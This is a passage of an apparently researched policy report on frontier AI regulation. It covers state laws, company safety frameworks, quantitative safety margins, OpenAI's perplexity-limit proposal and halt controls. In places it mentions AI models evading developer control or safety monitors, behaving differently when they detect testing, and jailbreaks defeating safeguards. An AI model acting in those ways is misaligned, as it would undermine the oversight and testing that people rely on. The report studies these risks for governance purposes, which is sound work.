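| Incident reports | Report within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Very little |

Most entries in the middle column begin with "describe". *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, says the bill's author was trying to step back from direct mandates and rely on transparency. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving government bodies the power to verify their claims. A year after the law passed, the report still treats the level of detail in a framework as a question for California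 to settle.

The lenient developer in the previous section, which accepts any risk short of a novice getting all 100 steps right, can keep its risk criteria private under ISO/IEC 42001. SB 53, however, would require it to publish its approach to thresholds on its website, where journalists, customers and rivals could read it. The developer could redact trade secrets and material that affects security, but it would have to describe the kind of information it removed and explain why.

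### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is law but does not yet bind anyone. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but complained in a memorandum that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that amendments of 27 March 2026 aligned it with SB 53. From 1 January 2027, large frontier developers will have to file disclosures, publish and adhere to a framework, and report incidents, according to Davis Polk's *New York Joins California Regulating Development Frontier AI Models*. The amended act also gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to make rules. That power could matter a great deal for standards, because a regulator can write a specific requirement, or refer to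 a standard that contains one, without new legislation.

The governor of Illinois signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) notes that it is the first state law to require an annual audit by an independent third party. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives 1 January 2028 as the start of the framework and audit duties. The Daily Herald, an Illinois newspaper, reported before the signing that penalties could reach $3 million per violation.

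A late draft (the engrossed bill) of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeats California's wording on standards and sets out requirements for the audit. The auditor must have experience working with frontier model safety experts, may have no financial interest in the developer, and gets access to unredacted documents. In the report, the auditor states whether the developer "substantially complied" and assesses its internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report.

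This audit would correct two weaknesses of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, because the developer couldn't exclude its frontier models from the scope and the public would see more than a certification badge. But the auditor would still compare the developer with its own framework. A developer could pass even if it openly accepted, in that framework, a large gain in novices' ability to make a virus.

A federal law could override all three state laws. SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law preempts it, and CSIS notes that a December 2025 executive order created a task force to challenge state AI laws.

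### Where the sources differ on each requirement

The laws and the company frameworks agree more on the headings than on the content. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The second category seems to exclude an attack on a power grid in which a gang directs the model through every step, because humans are overseeing the model. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538*, the enacted version of SB 315, uses the same casualty and damage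 thresholds.

Companies choose which risks their frameworks cover. According to METR, Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks in late 2025 covered weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. Google DeepMind's also covered harmful manipulation and misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. Meta's covered only cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons. By mid-2026 it also had provisions on loss of control, which the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) describes as a constructive attempt.

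Companies measure capability thresholds against different baselines. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons is "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to a novice, compared with the tools available in 2021. Meta's 2025 threshold depended on whether a model would "uniquely enable" an attack. Suppose one company already sells a model that helps novices get 35 steps right instead of 20, and a second company builds a model with the same effect. The second model is as worrying as the first when compared with the tools of 2021, but it would not reach Meta's threshold because it enables nothing unique.

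Stelling and colleagues found similar comparisons with competitors in the frameworks of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They worry that when one company lowers its standards, the baseline for the others falls too. They also report a counterargument from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, that fixed thresholds could disadvantage a careful company if its competitors continue with weaker safeguards. Both points seem right. But relative thresholds have another drawback for a standard, because an auditor would have to assess other companies' models to find out whether the audited company had crossed its own threshold.

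Anthropic's 2025 framework was the only one that specified testing both at fixed intervals and as the computing power used for training grew. Naver, a South Korean company, promised to test every three months or whenever performance increased sixfold. In the study by Stelling and colleagues, seven of the twelve companies scored 10% or less for specifying when they would test. A developer that tests only before release satisfies the wording of SB 53 if it also reviews its assessments before extensive internal use.

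The frameworks are least precise about safeguards. OpenAI's requires them before deployment for a model with "High" capability and during development for one with "Critical" capability. No company, including OpenAI, committed to a numerical standard for how effective safeguards must be, such as a success rate below 1% for jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards.

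Security requirements are more concrete, probably because companies can borrow from ordinary cybersecurity. Amazon's framework names particular encryption standards, and Google DeepMind's refers to a scale of security levels from RAND, an American research institute. Companies can therefore take requirements for their frontier frameworks from outside documents when suitable ones exist. The state laws are weaker on security than they look. Under SB 53, the theft of model weights is a reportable incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a foreign intelligence service could steal a developer's most dangerous model without the developer having to report it under that heading.

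SB 53 covers internal use more than many voluntary promises do, and the quarterly summaries go to the state confidentially. The Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI evaluate the risks of internal use before deploying a model broadly inside the company.

Lawmakers have disagreed most openly about outside assessment. CSIS reports that California's legislators added mandatory third-party evaluation to SB 53 in July 2025 and later removed it, and that New York dropped a similar requirement after fierce opposition. Among the companies, the Emirati developer G42 made the firmest promise, which was to have an external audit every year. In its 2025 framework, Anthropic promised reviews about once a year but limited them to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". An ISO/IEC 42001 audit is limited in much the same way, so a certifier could probably carry out this kind of review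 with little change.

Incident reporting is the firmest of the eight requirements, and the only one for which the laws consistently set a number. New York and the engrossed Illinois bill allow 72 hours to report an incident, while California allows 15 days if the incident poses no imminent danger to life. The EU Code's deadlines depend on severity. ISO/IEC 42001 requires only a plan for telling users about incidents. It doesn't set any of these deadlines, though a developer could include them in the plan.

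### How much the company frameworks commit to

Counting how many frameworks contain a given element makes them look stronger than they are, because a vague promise counts as much as a precise one. To measure this difference, Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI scored twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. The criteria adapt risk management from industries such as nuclear power and aviation, and fall into four equally weighted groups: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and governance. A framework scored 0% on a criterion if it did not mention the subject and 100% if it met the highest standard, and "we may" earned less than "we will". One researcher scored the first three groups and another scored governance, then two more checked the results for consistency.

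Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33% and G42 with 24%, though the study discloses that SaferAI helped write G42's framework. Meta scored 21%, Google DeepMind 20%, and Cohere came last with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 51%.

No company scored above 25% on quantitative capability thresholds, and eight of the twelve scored 10% or less. Most thresholds used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without defining how much uplift was meaningful. OpenAI gave one of the few numbers. Its threshold for AI self-improvement included achieving a generation's worth of model progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. All twelve companies scored zero for expressing the risk they would tolerate as a severity multiplied by a probability.

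Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI 50% on having a policy to put development on hold when safeguards fall short, and gave the other eight companies 25% or less. METR had found conditions for halting development in eight of the same twelve companies' frameworks. The results are compatible because METR recorded only whether a framework contained such conditions, while Stelling and colleagues gave lower scores when the conditions were hedged or incomplete.

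The scores also suggest where a management-system standard could help. In governance, the companies' best practices combined would score 75%, although the median score was only 20%. In risk analysis and evaluation, which includes setting thresholds, the combined best practices would score only 28%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that governance can draw on long experience in banking and aviation, whereas some methods for analysing frontier risks may not exist yet. If so, a standard like ISO/IEC 42001 is strongest where companies already have good examples to follow. It can require a company to make someone responsible for a risk, but it can't supply a way to measure that risk if nobody has developed one.

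### The objection that scores reward paperwork

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company's written framework may not match its practices. A developer with excellent internal practices but a terse framework would score badly, while one that ignored its own detailed framework would score well. They cite xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card (a document describing a model and its tests), even though its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results. They also concede that a company can get credit for defining a threshold that is far too high to be useful.

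Some of their results fit the objection. On 24 of the 65 criteria, a company outside the five leaders in model capabilities scored best. Companies behind the frontier may find it easier to make ambitious promises because they are less likely to have to keep them soon.

They reply that the criteria cover things a developer ought to document publicly. Detailed promises may expose a company to legal liability, but that is part of being accountable. A low score therefore means that the framework, taken at face value, probably describes inadequate risk management, whatever the company does in private.

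The reply is persuasive as a guide to what outsiders can enforce, but much less so as a guide to which company is safest. California's attorney general can penalise a developer for breaking its framework, and a certifier can report a breach of the company's own criteria, but neither can do much to enforce good intentions that the company never wrote down. A law that penalises companies for breaking their commitments also gives them a reason to commit to less.

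Some frameworks became vaguer during the study. Google DeepMind first defined a threshold for AI research partly as double the 2020–2024 rate of progress, but its next edition referred only to "substantially accelerating from historical rates". In August 2025, xAI replaced "would" with "may" in several commitments. Neither company clearly justified its changes, so outsiders could not easily tell whether it had learned something or was retreating from its commitments.

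### A second opinion from the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks, looks beyond the companies' frameworks. Its summer 2026 index covers nine companies and 37 indicators, with evidence up to 3 June 2026 that includes benchmark results, model cards and a survey of the companies. Seven outside experts graded each company, deciding for themselves how to weight the indicators, and the institute averaged the grades. This only partly solves the problem of relying on paperwork, because the survey answers still come from the companies.

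Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, Meta got a D+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. For safety frameworks alone, Anthropic got a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C-. Stelling and colleagues' assessment has the same leaders but ranks Meta above Google DeepMind. They had already noticed this kind of disagreement with other rankings and attributed it to their focus on explicit commitments, which Google DeepMind hedged more than Meta.

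The index is more recent than the SaferAI scores, which matters because the frameworks change quickly. Stelling and colleagues scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic replaced with version 3 in February 2026. The Future of Life Institute found that the leading companies had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but that these sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds, truly independent audits and clear decision-making authority. It also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own.

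Anthropic at least explained its change at length, and Stelling and colleagues cite this as an example of how to revise a framework openly. SB 53 now also requires every large frontier developer to publish a justification within 30 days of any material change to its framework. But the law doesn't require the justification to be convincing, and it gives no agency the power to reject it.

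## Does any standard set a quantitative safety margin for frontier models?

None of the standards and laws covered so far sets a numerical safety margin for frontier models. The EU's Code of Practice comes closest. It requires a margin but lets each developer choose the size. To choose well, a developer has to know what it is measuring and roughly how wrong the measurement could be, and experts disagree about both for frontier models.

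### Margins in engineering

A manufacturer that rates a ladder for 150 kilograms might build it to hold 600. Engineers call this four-to-one ratio a safety factor. It allows for weak aluminium, years of wear, or a heavy user carrying a bag of cement. A margin can also be a fixed amount, like the 25 points in the first section's example. Fixed amounts suit test scores, while safety factors suit rates and probabilities, where estimates can easily be off tenfold.

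Aviation has one of the best-known numerical safety limits. The US Federal Aviation Administration requires catastrophic failures, which would prevent continued safe flight and landing, to occur less than once per billion flight hours. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos et al., 2025) converts this to one such failure in 114,155 years of continuous flight by a single aircraft.

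The figure is a limit on risk, and the margin is how far below that limit a design's risk falls. No manufacturer could demonstrate either by test flights alone, because showing with 95% confidence that an aircraft met the limit would take about three billion flight hours without a catastrophe, or some 340,000 years of continuous flight for one plane.

Engineers calculate the risk from its parts instead. Campos and colleagues describe the two main tools, which the nuclear industry also uses. An event tree starts with something going wrong and follows the possible consequences. A fault tree starts with the accident and works backwards to the combinations of failures that could cause it.

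Suppose, using invented failure rates, that an aircraft is lost only if two control systems fail in the same hour, and each fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, both happen together once in ten billion hours, ten times better than the limit. But if one failure in a hundred has a cause that disables both systems, such as a fire, the aircraft is lost once in ten million hours, a hundred times worse than the limit, even though each system is as reliable as before. AI safeguards have the same problem, because one trick may get past several filters.

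Some regulators use two limits. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites Britain's nuclear regulator, which considers a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant per year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. An operator whose estimate falls just under the upper limit would therefore still have to reduce the risk nearly 100-fold for the regulator to consider it broadly acceptable.

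### What the margin applies to

A frontier developer could apply a safety margin to a capability score, a safeguard's failure rate, or the estimated risk. People sometimes say "safety margin" without specifying which, and a company can have a generous margin on one and none on the others.

A capability score measures what the model can do. The strict developer in the second section set a limit of 5 steps on the gain in novices' plans for making a virus. If it added safeguards once the gain reached 3 steps, it would have a margin of 2 steps. The margin is fairly easy to audit, because the auditor needs only the limit and the trial results. But the margin doesn't measure how much harm a gain of 5 steps would cause.

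The failure rate of a safeguard is the share of dangerous requests that get through. A developer that can tolerate a rate of 1% might aim for 0.2%, a fivefold margin, to allow for attacks that its testers didn't think of. But the tolerable rate depends on the model. A filter that misses 1% of dangerous requests may be adequate for a model that can provide little information about viruses, but dangerously weak for one that can provide a lot.

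Estimated risk combines both of these with facts about the outside world, such as how many people will try to misuse the model and how much damage they could do. It is closest to what the public cares about, but it is also the hardest to measure because the developer doesn't control most of those facts and often has no data on them.

### The Code's margin and ISO/IEC 42001's risk criteria

The EU Code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) requires signatories to incorporate a safety margin when they apply their criteria for accepting a systemic risk. This requirement is in Measure 4.1, which also requires tiers of model capability. The margin must be appropriate for the risk and take account of limitations, changes and uncertainties in the sources of the risk, its assessment, and the effectiveness of safeguards.

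The Code gives examples of each: a model's capabilities may improve after the assessment, the assessors may have failed to bring out everything the model can do (under-elicitation), and users may find a way around the safeguards. The first two concern the capability score and the third the safeguard's failure rate, so a signatory that considered only its test scores would miss part of the requirement.

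The Code doesn't provide a number or formula for the safety margin. A signatory could choose a margin of 2 steps, 10 points or a factor of five, but would have to defend it as appropriate. The chapter gives some support to a regulator who disagrees, because its signatories recognise that appropriate measures will often require at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. A developer that based its margin on an outdated test would have trouble meeting that principle.

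ISO/IEC 42001 has no equivalent. Its clauses on risk criteria and risk assessment don't require any distance between the result and the criterion.

Suppose a developer accepts gains of up to 5 steps, and a trial measures a gain of exactly 5, with an error of 2 steps either way. The true gain could be 7. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the developer may accept the risk. An auditor could ask whether a trial with such a large error is "valid", but could not object that the result is too close to the limit. A signatory to the Code would have to allow for the error, either by acting at a measured gain of 3 steps or by explaining why another margin was appropriate.

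The Code and ISO/IEC 42001 are more alike in who sets the limit. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the Code lets providers decide how much risk is acceptable, just as ISO/IEC 42001 lets organisations decide. CSET considers it critical that providers must define their criteria in advance under the Code, because this stops them from adjusting their tolerance when a release is due. Under ISO/IEC 42001, a company could loosen its criteria the week before a release if it followed its own procedure for changes.

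A developer that has signed the Code can make its safety margin auditable by writing it into its ISO/IEC 42001 risk criteria. METR's (2025) template, which draws mainly on the Code, could help with the drafting. It includes sections on deciding whether a risk is acceptable, estimating when a model will reach higher tiers, and the effectiveness of safeguards. A developer has to consider these subjects when it sets a margin, but it would still have to choose the size itself.

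### From a risk tolerance to paired thresholds

SaferAI, the non-profit that scored the company frameworks, has proposed a way to derive the numbers instead of picking them. In its framework, by Campos and colleagues, a developer first sets a risk tolerance, a level of risk that it commits not to exceed. Ideally this is a probability multiplied by a severity over a period of time, such as less than a given chance per year of a given amount of economic damage. Where severity is hard to quantify, the developer can describe a scenario and limit its probability. One of the paper's examples is at most a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

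A test cannot measure such a probability directly, so the developer needs a risk model, which breaks the path to harm into steps and estimates how likely each step is. For a cyberattack, one step might be finding a vulnerability in a company's software. The estimates can come from a Delphi survey, in which experts give their judgments over several rounds and see one another's reasoning in between. The experts might be asked which hacking task a model would have to be able to complete to raise a criminal group's chance of planting malware in a large company by ten percentage points. A test made up of such tasks would link a model's score to an estimate of real-world risk, which most benchmarks do not do.

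The risk model produces thresholds in pairs, one for a key risk indicator and one for a key control indicator. A key risk indicator is a measurable sign of danger, usually the AI model's score on a test of dangerous capabilities. A key control indicator measures how well the safeguards work, such as how many times per month users get around them. If the AI model reaches the risk threshold, the developer must meet the matching control threshold.

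In a fictional example from Campos and colleagues, a developer whose model solves 60% of Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, must maintain RAND's security level 3 to keep the annual chance of $500 million in damage below 1%. Any two of capability, security and risk tolerance determine the third, so a developer that wants to keep its tolerance and can't improve its security has to limit the model's capability. They think developers are usually in this position, because few safeguards exist against the gravest risks. Under their framework, a developer that can't reach the control threshold, which is the security level in this example, must pause development.

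Under the framework, developers should also watch for changes outside the company, such as wider criminal use of language models, because a model that was safe enough last year may not be once criminals have better tools for using it. They should design their tests to give upper-bound estimates of capability and repeat them at fixed intervals and as training uses more computing power. An upper bound already contains some margin, but the Cybench example adds no more, so it would keep the risk within the tolerance only if every estimate in the risk model were right.

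The link between a test score and a sum of money is the weakest part. Campos and colleagues concede in a footnote that such links are hard to establish with current methods. None of the twelve company frameworks that SaferAI scored stated a risk tolerance in this form.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 50 people a year try to use a model for a particular kind of serious attack, and without safeguards, 2% of them would succeed because of the model's help. The developer tolerates 0.005 successes a year, or one every 200 years on average.

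Let A be the number of attempts, p the chance that an attempt would succeed without safeguards, and s the share of otherwise successful attempts that the safeguards stop. The expected number of successes a year is

R = A × p × (1 − s).

Without safeguards, R is 50 × 0.02, or one success a year. To reduce R to 0.005, the safeguards must stop at least 199 of every 200 attempts that would otherwise succeed, so s must be at least 99.5%. In SaferAI's terms, p depends on the risk indicator and s is the control indicator.

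If the developer adds a fivefold margin and aims for 0.001 successes a year, the safeguards may miss only one in 1,000, and s rises to 99.9%. Under the risk model, a fivefold margin on the estimated risk also cuts the safeguards' allowed miss rate fivefold.

The next task is to show that the safeguards are this good. Suppose testers make n attempts and the safeguards stop all of them. If the true failure rate were f, the chance of such a clean run would be (1 − f) multiplied by itself n times. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below f, the developer needs that chance to be no more than 5%:

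(1 − f)ⁿ ≤ 0.05.

For small failure rates, n is roughly 3/f. A limit of 0.5% therefore requires about 600 tests, and a limit of 0.1% about 3,000. If the safeguards fail once, the developer needs more tests to support the same claim.

| | No margin | Fivefold margin |
|---|---|---|
| Expected successes allowed per year | 0.005 | 0.001 |
| Share of otherwise successful attempts to stop | 99.5% | 99.9% |
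| Tests needed with no failures | About 600 | About 3,000 |
| Tests needed with one failure | About 950 | About 4,700 |

A developer that ran a smaller test, with 100 attempts and no failures, could claim only that the failure rate was below about 3%. On the same assumptions, that would allow up to 0.03 successful attacks a year, six times the tolerance. The developer could truthfully report that its safeguards "blocked 100% of attacks", but this result would not support a release.

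The 95% requirement covers only sampling error. The fivefold margin has to cover everything else, including errors in A and p. If 200 people a year made attempts instead of 50, the risk would be four times as high, and a developer whose safeguards stopped 99.9% would still be within its tolerance. If those attempts also had a 6% chance of success instead of 2%, the risk would be twelve times the original estimate. The developer would then expect 0.012 successes a year, more than twice its tolerance, even if its safeguards had passed every test.

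The phrase "otherwise successful" also means that the tests have to resemble attempts by people with a real chance of success. Of the 50 people in the example, only one would have succeeded, so a filter that stopped the other 49 and missed that one would have blocked 98% of attempts without preventing any harm. Running 3,000 realistic tests would be expensive because few testers have the skills of a competent bioweapons maker. A developer also can't let testers carry a plan through to see whether it works.

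### Where the calculation breaks down

The calculation assumes that each test is an independent draw from the attempts the model will face in use. This is roughly true for aircraft parts, which fail through wear and chance. It is not true for attacks on a model, because attackers look for the weakest point and learn from each failure.

An attacker can try more than once. If each attempt has a one in 1,000 chance of getting past the safeguards, someone who makes 700 different attempts has about an even chance of succeeding at least once. The 3,000 clean tests would badly understate the risk from this person, even if they were accurate about single attempts. A developer could respond by measuring the failure rate per attacker instead of per attempt, or by banning accounts after a few suspicious requests. Neither helps much once someone has stolen the model's weights, because the thief can run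 the model in private as often as they like.

Attackers also share what they learn. Suppose someone publishes a jailbreak that completely defeats the safeguards, and the developer takes five weeks to fix it. In the example, one attempt a year would succeed without safeguards, and it has roughly a 10% chance of falling in those five weeks. That alone adds almost 0.1 to the expected number of successes, nearly twenty times the tolerance. The developer would miss its target even if the safeguards were perfect for the rest of the year. In such cases, the speed of the repair matters more than the failure rate on the day of release. As with the fire that disables both control systems, a single cause makes many unlikely failures certain.

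Tests can be unrepresentative even without clever attackers. If a developer produces 3,000 tests by having a program reword ten requests, the result is statistically closer to ten tests than to 3,000. The testers may write only in English, give up after an hour, or lack tools that criminals have. The model may also detect that it is being tested and behave more cautiously than it would in use. In each case, the 95% applies to attempts like those tested, and real-world attempts may be quite different.

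Campos and colleagues' framework addresses some of this by requiring evaluators to try as hard as the likely attackers would, including by giving the model more computing power when it answers. It also requires independent third parties to vet the methods, and developers to keep monitoring both kinds of indicator after release. These measures should make the tests more representative. But attackers don't act at random, so a sound margin against them has to include a judgment about how inventive they will be.

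### Are risk estimates reliable enough to use?

Koessler and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) argue that developers shouldn't yet base decisions to deploy a model on risk estimates alone. They consider risk thresholds, which limit the likelihood and severity of harm, more principled than capability thresholds, because harm is what people want to avoid. But estimates of AI risk are still "highly unreliable", and capabilities are easier to measure.

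The worked example supports them. Suppose experts can say only that 5 to 500 people a year will make an attempt and that 0.2% to 20% of them would succeed. Together, those ranges allow anything from 0.01 to 100 successes a year, a ten-thousandfold difference. Safeguards would have to stop half of the otherwise successful attempts in the best case and 99.995% in the worst. Showing the latter would take about 60,000 tests without a failure. A fivefold margin would cover little of this uncertainty, and a margin that covered all of it would probably rule out every capable model.

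Koessler and colleagues also worry that a risk threshold may encourage a company to produce artificially low estimates. Setting a threshold also involves deciding how to weigh the benefits of general-purpose models against their harms, how much to spend on safeguards and how to treat uncertainty, and a single number doesn't show how those decisions were made.

One reply is that a developer can't avoid accepting some level of risk, so it may as well write the level down. Campos and colleagues argue that companies already define their risk tolerance implicitly when they choose their safeguards, but outsiders can't tell what it is. A company that releases a model because its capability score is under the limit accepts whatever risk that score implies, and it doesn't know how much that is unless it has estimated the risk. Koessler and colleagues partly agree. They write that it is unclear whether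 companies' capability thresholds keep risk at an acceptable level, and they list advantages of risk thresholds, such as preventing motivated reasoning about what is acceptable.

A second reply is that capability tests are also open to the incentive to produce low estimates, since a company that wants to stay under a threshold can test its model half-heartedly. The Code's reference to under-elicitation suggests its drafters had noticed this. Still, an outside evaluator can repeat a capability test and get a higher score, but an outside expert who disputes the estimated number of would-be terrorists can only offer another opinion.

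The two groups also disagree less than their papers' titles might suggest. Koessler and colleagues at GovAI recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions. The framework from Campos and colleagues at SaferAI follows the same steps, and US nuclear regulators similarly use risk thresholds to determine which safety measures are adequate. The two groups differ on how binding the thresholds should be. Under SaferAI's framework, the risk tolerance determines the thresholds, and a developer that can't meet them has to stop. GovAI wants risk thresholds to inform decisions without being the sole basis of a strict rule, at least until the risk estimates improve.

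GovAI's position currently seems more workable for a standard. An auditor can check whether a developer acted when the gain in a trial reached 3 steps, but checking whether the risk is below 0.005 successes a year would mostly mean checking the developer's guesses. The developer should still record the risk estimate and its range, because the estimate is the only explanation of why the limit is 5 steps and not 50. Other experts can then see which assumption matters most and debate it.

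Both groups think regulators should decide how much risk is acceptable. Campos and colleagues point out that aircraft manufacturers don't set their own accident rate. Until regulators act, they say developers should consult the public and justify any large departure from the norms in other industries. A tolerance of a 10% chance per year of damage to critical infrastructure would be hard to justify, since it is far higher than one failure in a billion hours.

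### The perplexity proposal

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed a way to set common limits without estimating risk. Jakub Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that AI developers should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. If it gives the correct piece a probability of one in four on average (a geometric average), its perplexity is 4, the same as if it chose at random among four options. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. Researchers usually work with the logarithm of perplexity, which they call loss, and a lower loss means a better predictor. They measure loss after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a very large collection of text.

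Pachocki proposed "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements" that developers would commit not to cross until they had reached a concrete milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour. He also published OpenAI's own figures, which, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, fall from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest models. These must be losses, since perplexity can't go below 1. Pachocki didn't say where the first limit should be.

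OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, endorsed the idea on 30 November in the company statement *People must remain in control of the future*. They wanted developers to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and called perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the statement left out the first limit, who would check compliance, and what would happen to a developer that broke the rules.

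Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, observes that loss has remained a useful measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete. Once models answer nearly every question on a benchmark correctly, the benchmark is no longer informative and a limit based on it becomes useless. A limit based on loss also reflects improvements in training methods, which a limit on computing power misses.

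Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's loss curve, but identified three drawbacks of basing a limit on loss.

The most damaging problem is that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models practise tasks and receive rewards for good results. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's figures, which show almost the same loss for OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3, between 0.902 and 0.904. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, they get 127, 142.5 and 149. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than any of them, about 0.876, but scores 137, below o1 and o3.

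These figures show why a safety margin on loss wouldn't work by itself. A limit of 0.89 would block GPT-4.5 but permit o3, the more capable model. If a developer added a margin and stopped at 0.90, o3 would still pass. Any margin wide enough to stop o3 would in practice stop GPT-4o too, although o3 scores 22 points higher. A margin has to cover the error in a measurement, and here capability changed a great deal while loss hardly moved. A safety limit needs an upper bound on capabilities, but Kaplan's summary is that loss tends to give only a lower bound.

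OpenAI's data support the same conclusion over a longer period. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, noticed that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in those years must have come from later stages of training, and a limit on loss would have missed it. Pretraining has improved quickly again since GPT-5.3, so a limit would have more effect now than it would have then.

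Kaplan's second objection is that a developer can easily make its loss look worse, for example by changing how it trains, without making the model weaker. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme case in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model that never produced the letter Z would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text, because it would give some correct words a probability of zero, yet it could be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick at once, but to catch subtler ones they would have to read the training code and data, and sometimes they might not be able to tell a trick from ordinary research.

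The third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk that models will act against people's intentions. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news article on the reply, reports as evidence that Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning and has found signs that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. If Kaplan is right, such a limit could make equally capable models less safe.

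Larsen and colleagues list four difficulties that Pachocki himself acknowledged: comparing different companies' figures, connecting loss to evaluations that people can act on, accounting for advances outside pretraining, and not knowing how low loss can go. The comparison problem is currently serious because each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so a loss of 0.85 at OpenAI and one of 0.85 at Anthropic aren't equivalent. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fix this fairly easily with a shared set of test data. They are more worried that developers would keep discovering better training methods while the limit was in place, and could then advance very quickly once someone relaxed or broke it.

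They still support the proposal, even in a simple form, if a reasonable third party adjudicates it. They think the first version would set a baseline that developers could amend, and that its gaps are reasons to add other limits. Kaplan's objections are compatible with this. He didn't reject common limits, and Pachocki had always included "other measurements". Low loss indicates a capable model, so loss could work as a first filter, as Koessler and colleagues recommend for computing power. A model past the limit would get extra scrutiny, but a high loss wouldn't excuse a developer from running the other tests.

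According to Faisal, Kaplan would track three other things, namely the capability of the finished model, its ability to evade safety monitors, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Measuring capability would catch the difference between GPT-4o and o3. Measuring evasion is closer to a control indicator in SaferAI's sense, since it tests whether a safeguard works against the model itself. Kaplan also proposed placing outside auditors inside the companies to verify the measurements on models that the public can't use. The auditors would do the checking that OpenAI's statement assigned to no one, but they would need a limit to check the measurements against, and OpenAI has not yet proposed one.

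## Must a certified developer be able to halt development or deployment?

ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't require a certified developer to stop work on a dangerous model, or to show that it could. The EU's Code of Practice has a rule against proceeding while a risk is unacceptable, and most company frameworks have some kind of stopping clause, but they leave open much of what determines whether a halt happens in practice. In summer 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and a British government institute all halted some of their work, and settled many of those details only afterwards.

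### The parts of a halt control

The strict developer accepts a gain of at most 5 steps in novices' plans for making a virus. It could write this rule for models in training (the numbers are invented): if a trial measures a gain of 3 steps or more, the head of safety must stop the training run and all staff use of the model within 24 hours, and move the weights to storage with no internet connection. Work may resume once an outside laboratory has repeated the trial and measured a gain below 3 steps.

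This rule has seven parts: a trigger (3 steps), a measurement (the trial), a person who decides, a deadline, a list of what stops, a duty to secure the model in the meantime, and a condition for restarting. If the rule didn't fix the measurement, the company could commission an easier trial. If it didn't name who decides, the head of safety and the chief executive might each wait for the other to act. The deadline matters most during training, because the model may gain abilities while people argue about the result.

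A halt can apply to training, internal use, release or continued service to customers, and stopping one doesn't stop the others. A company that cancels a release but lets its staff keep using the model to write code has addressed the risk of misuse by customers, but not the risks of theft or loss of control. If a developer has published a model's weights, it can stop serving the model itself but can't take down the copies other people have downloaded.

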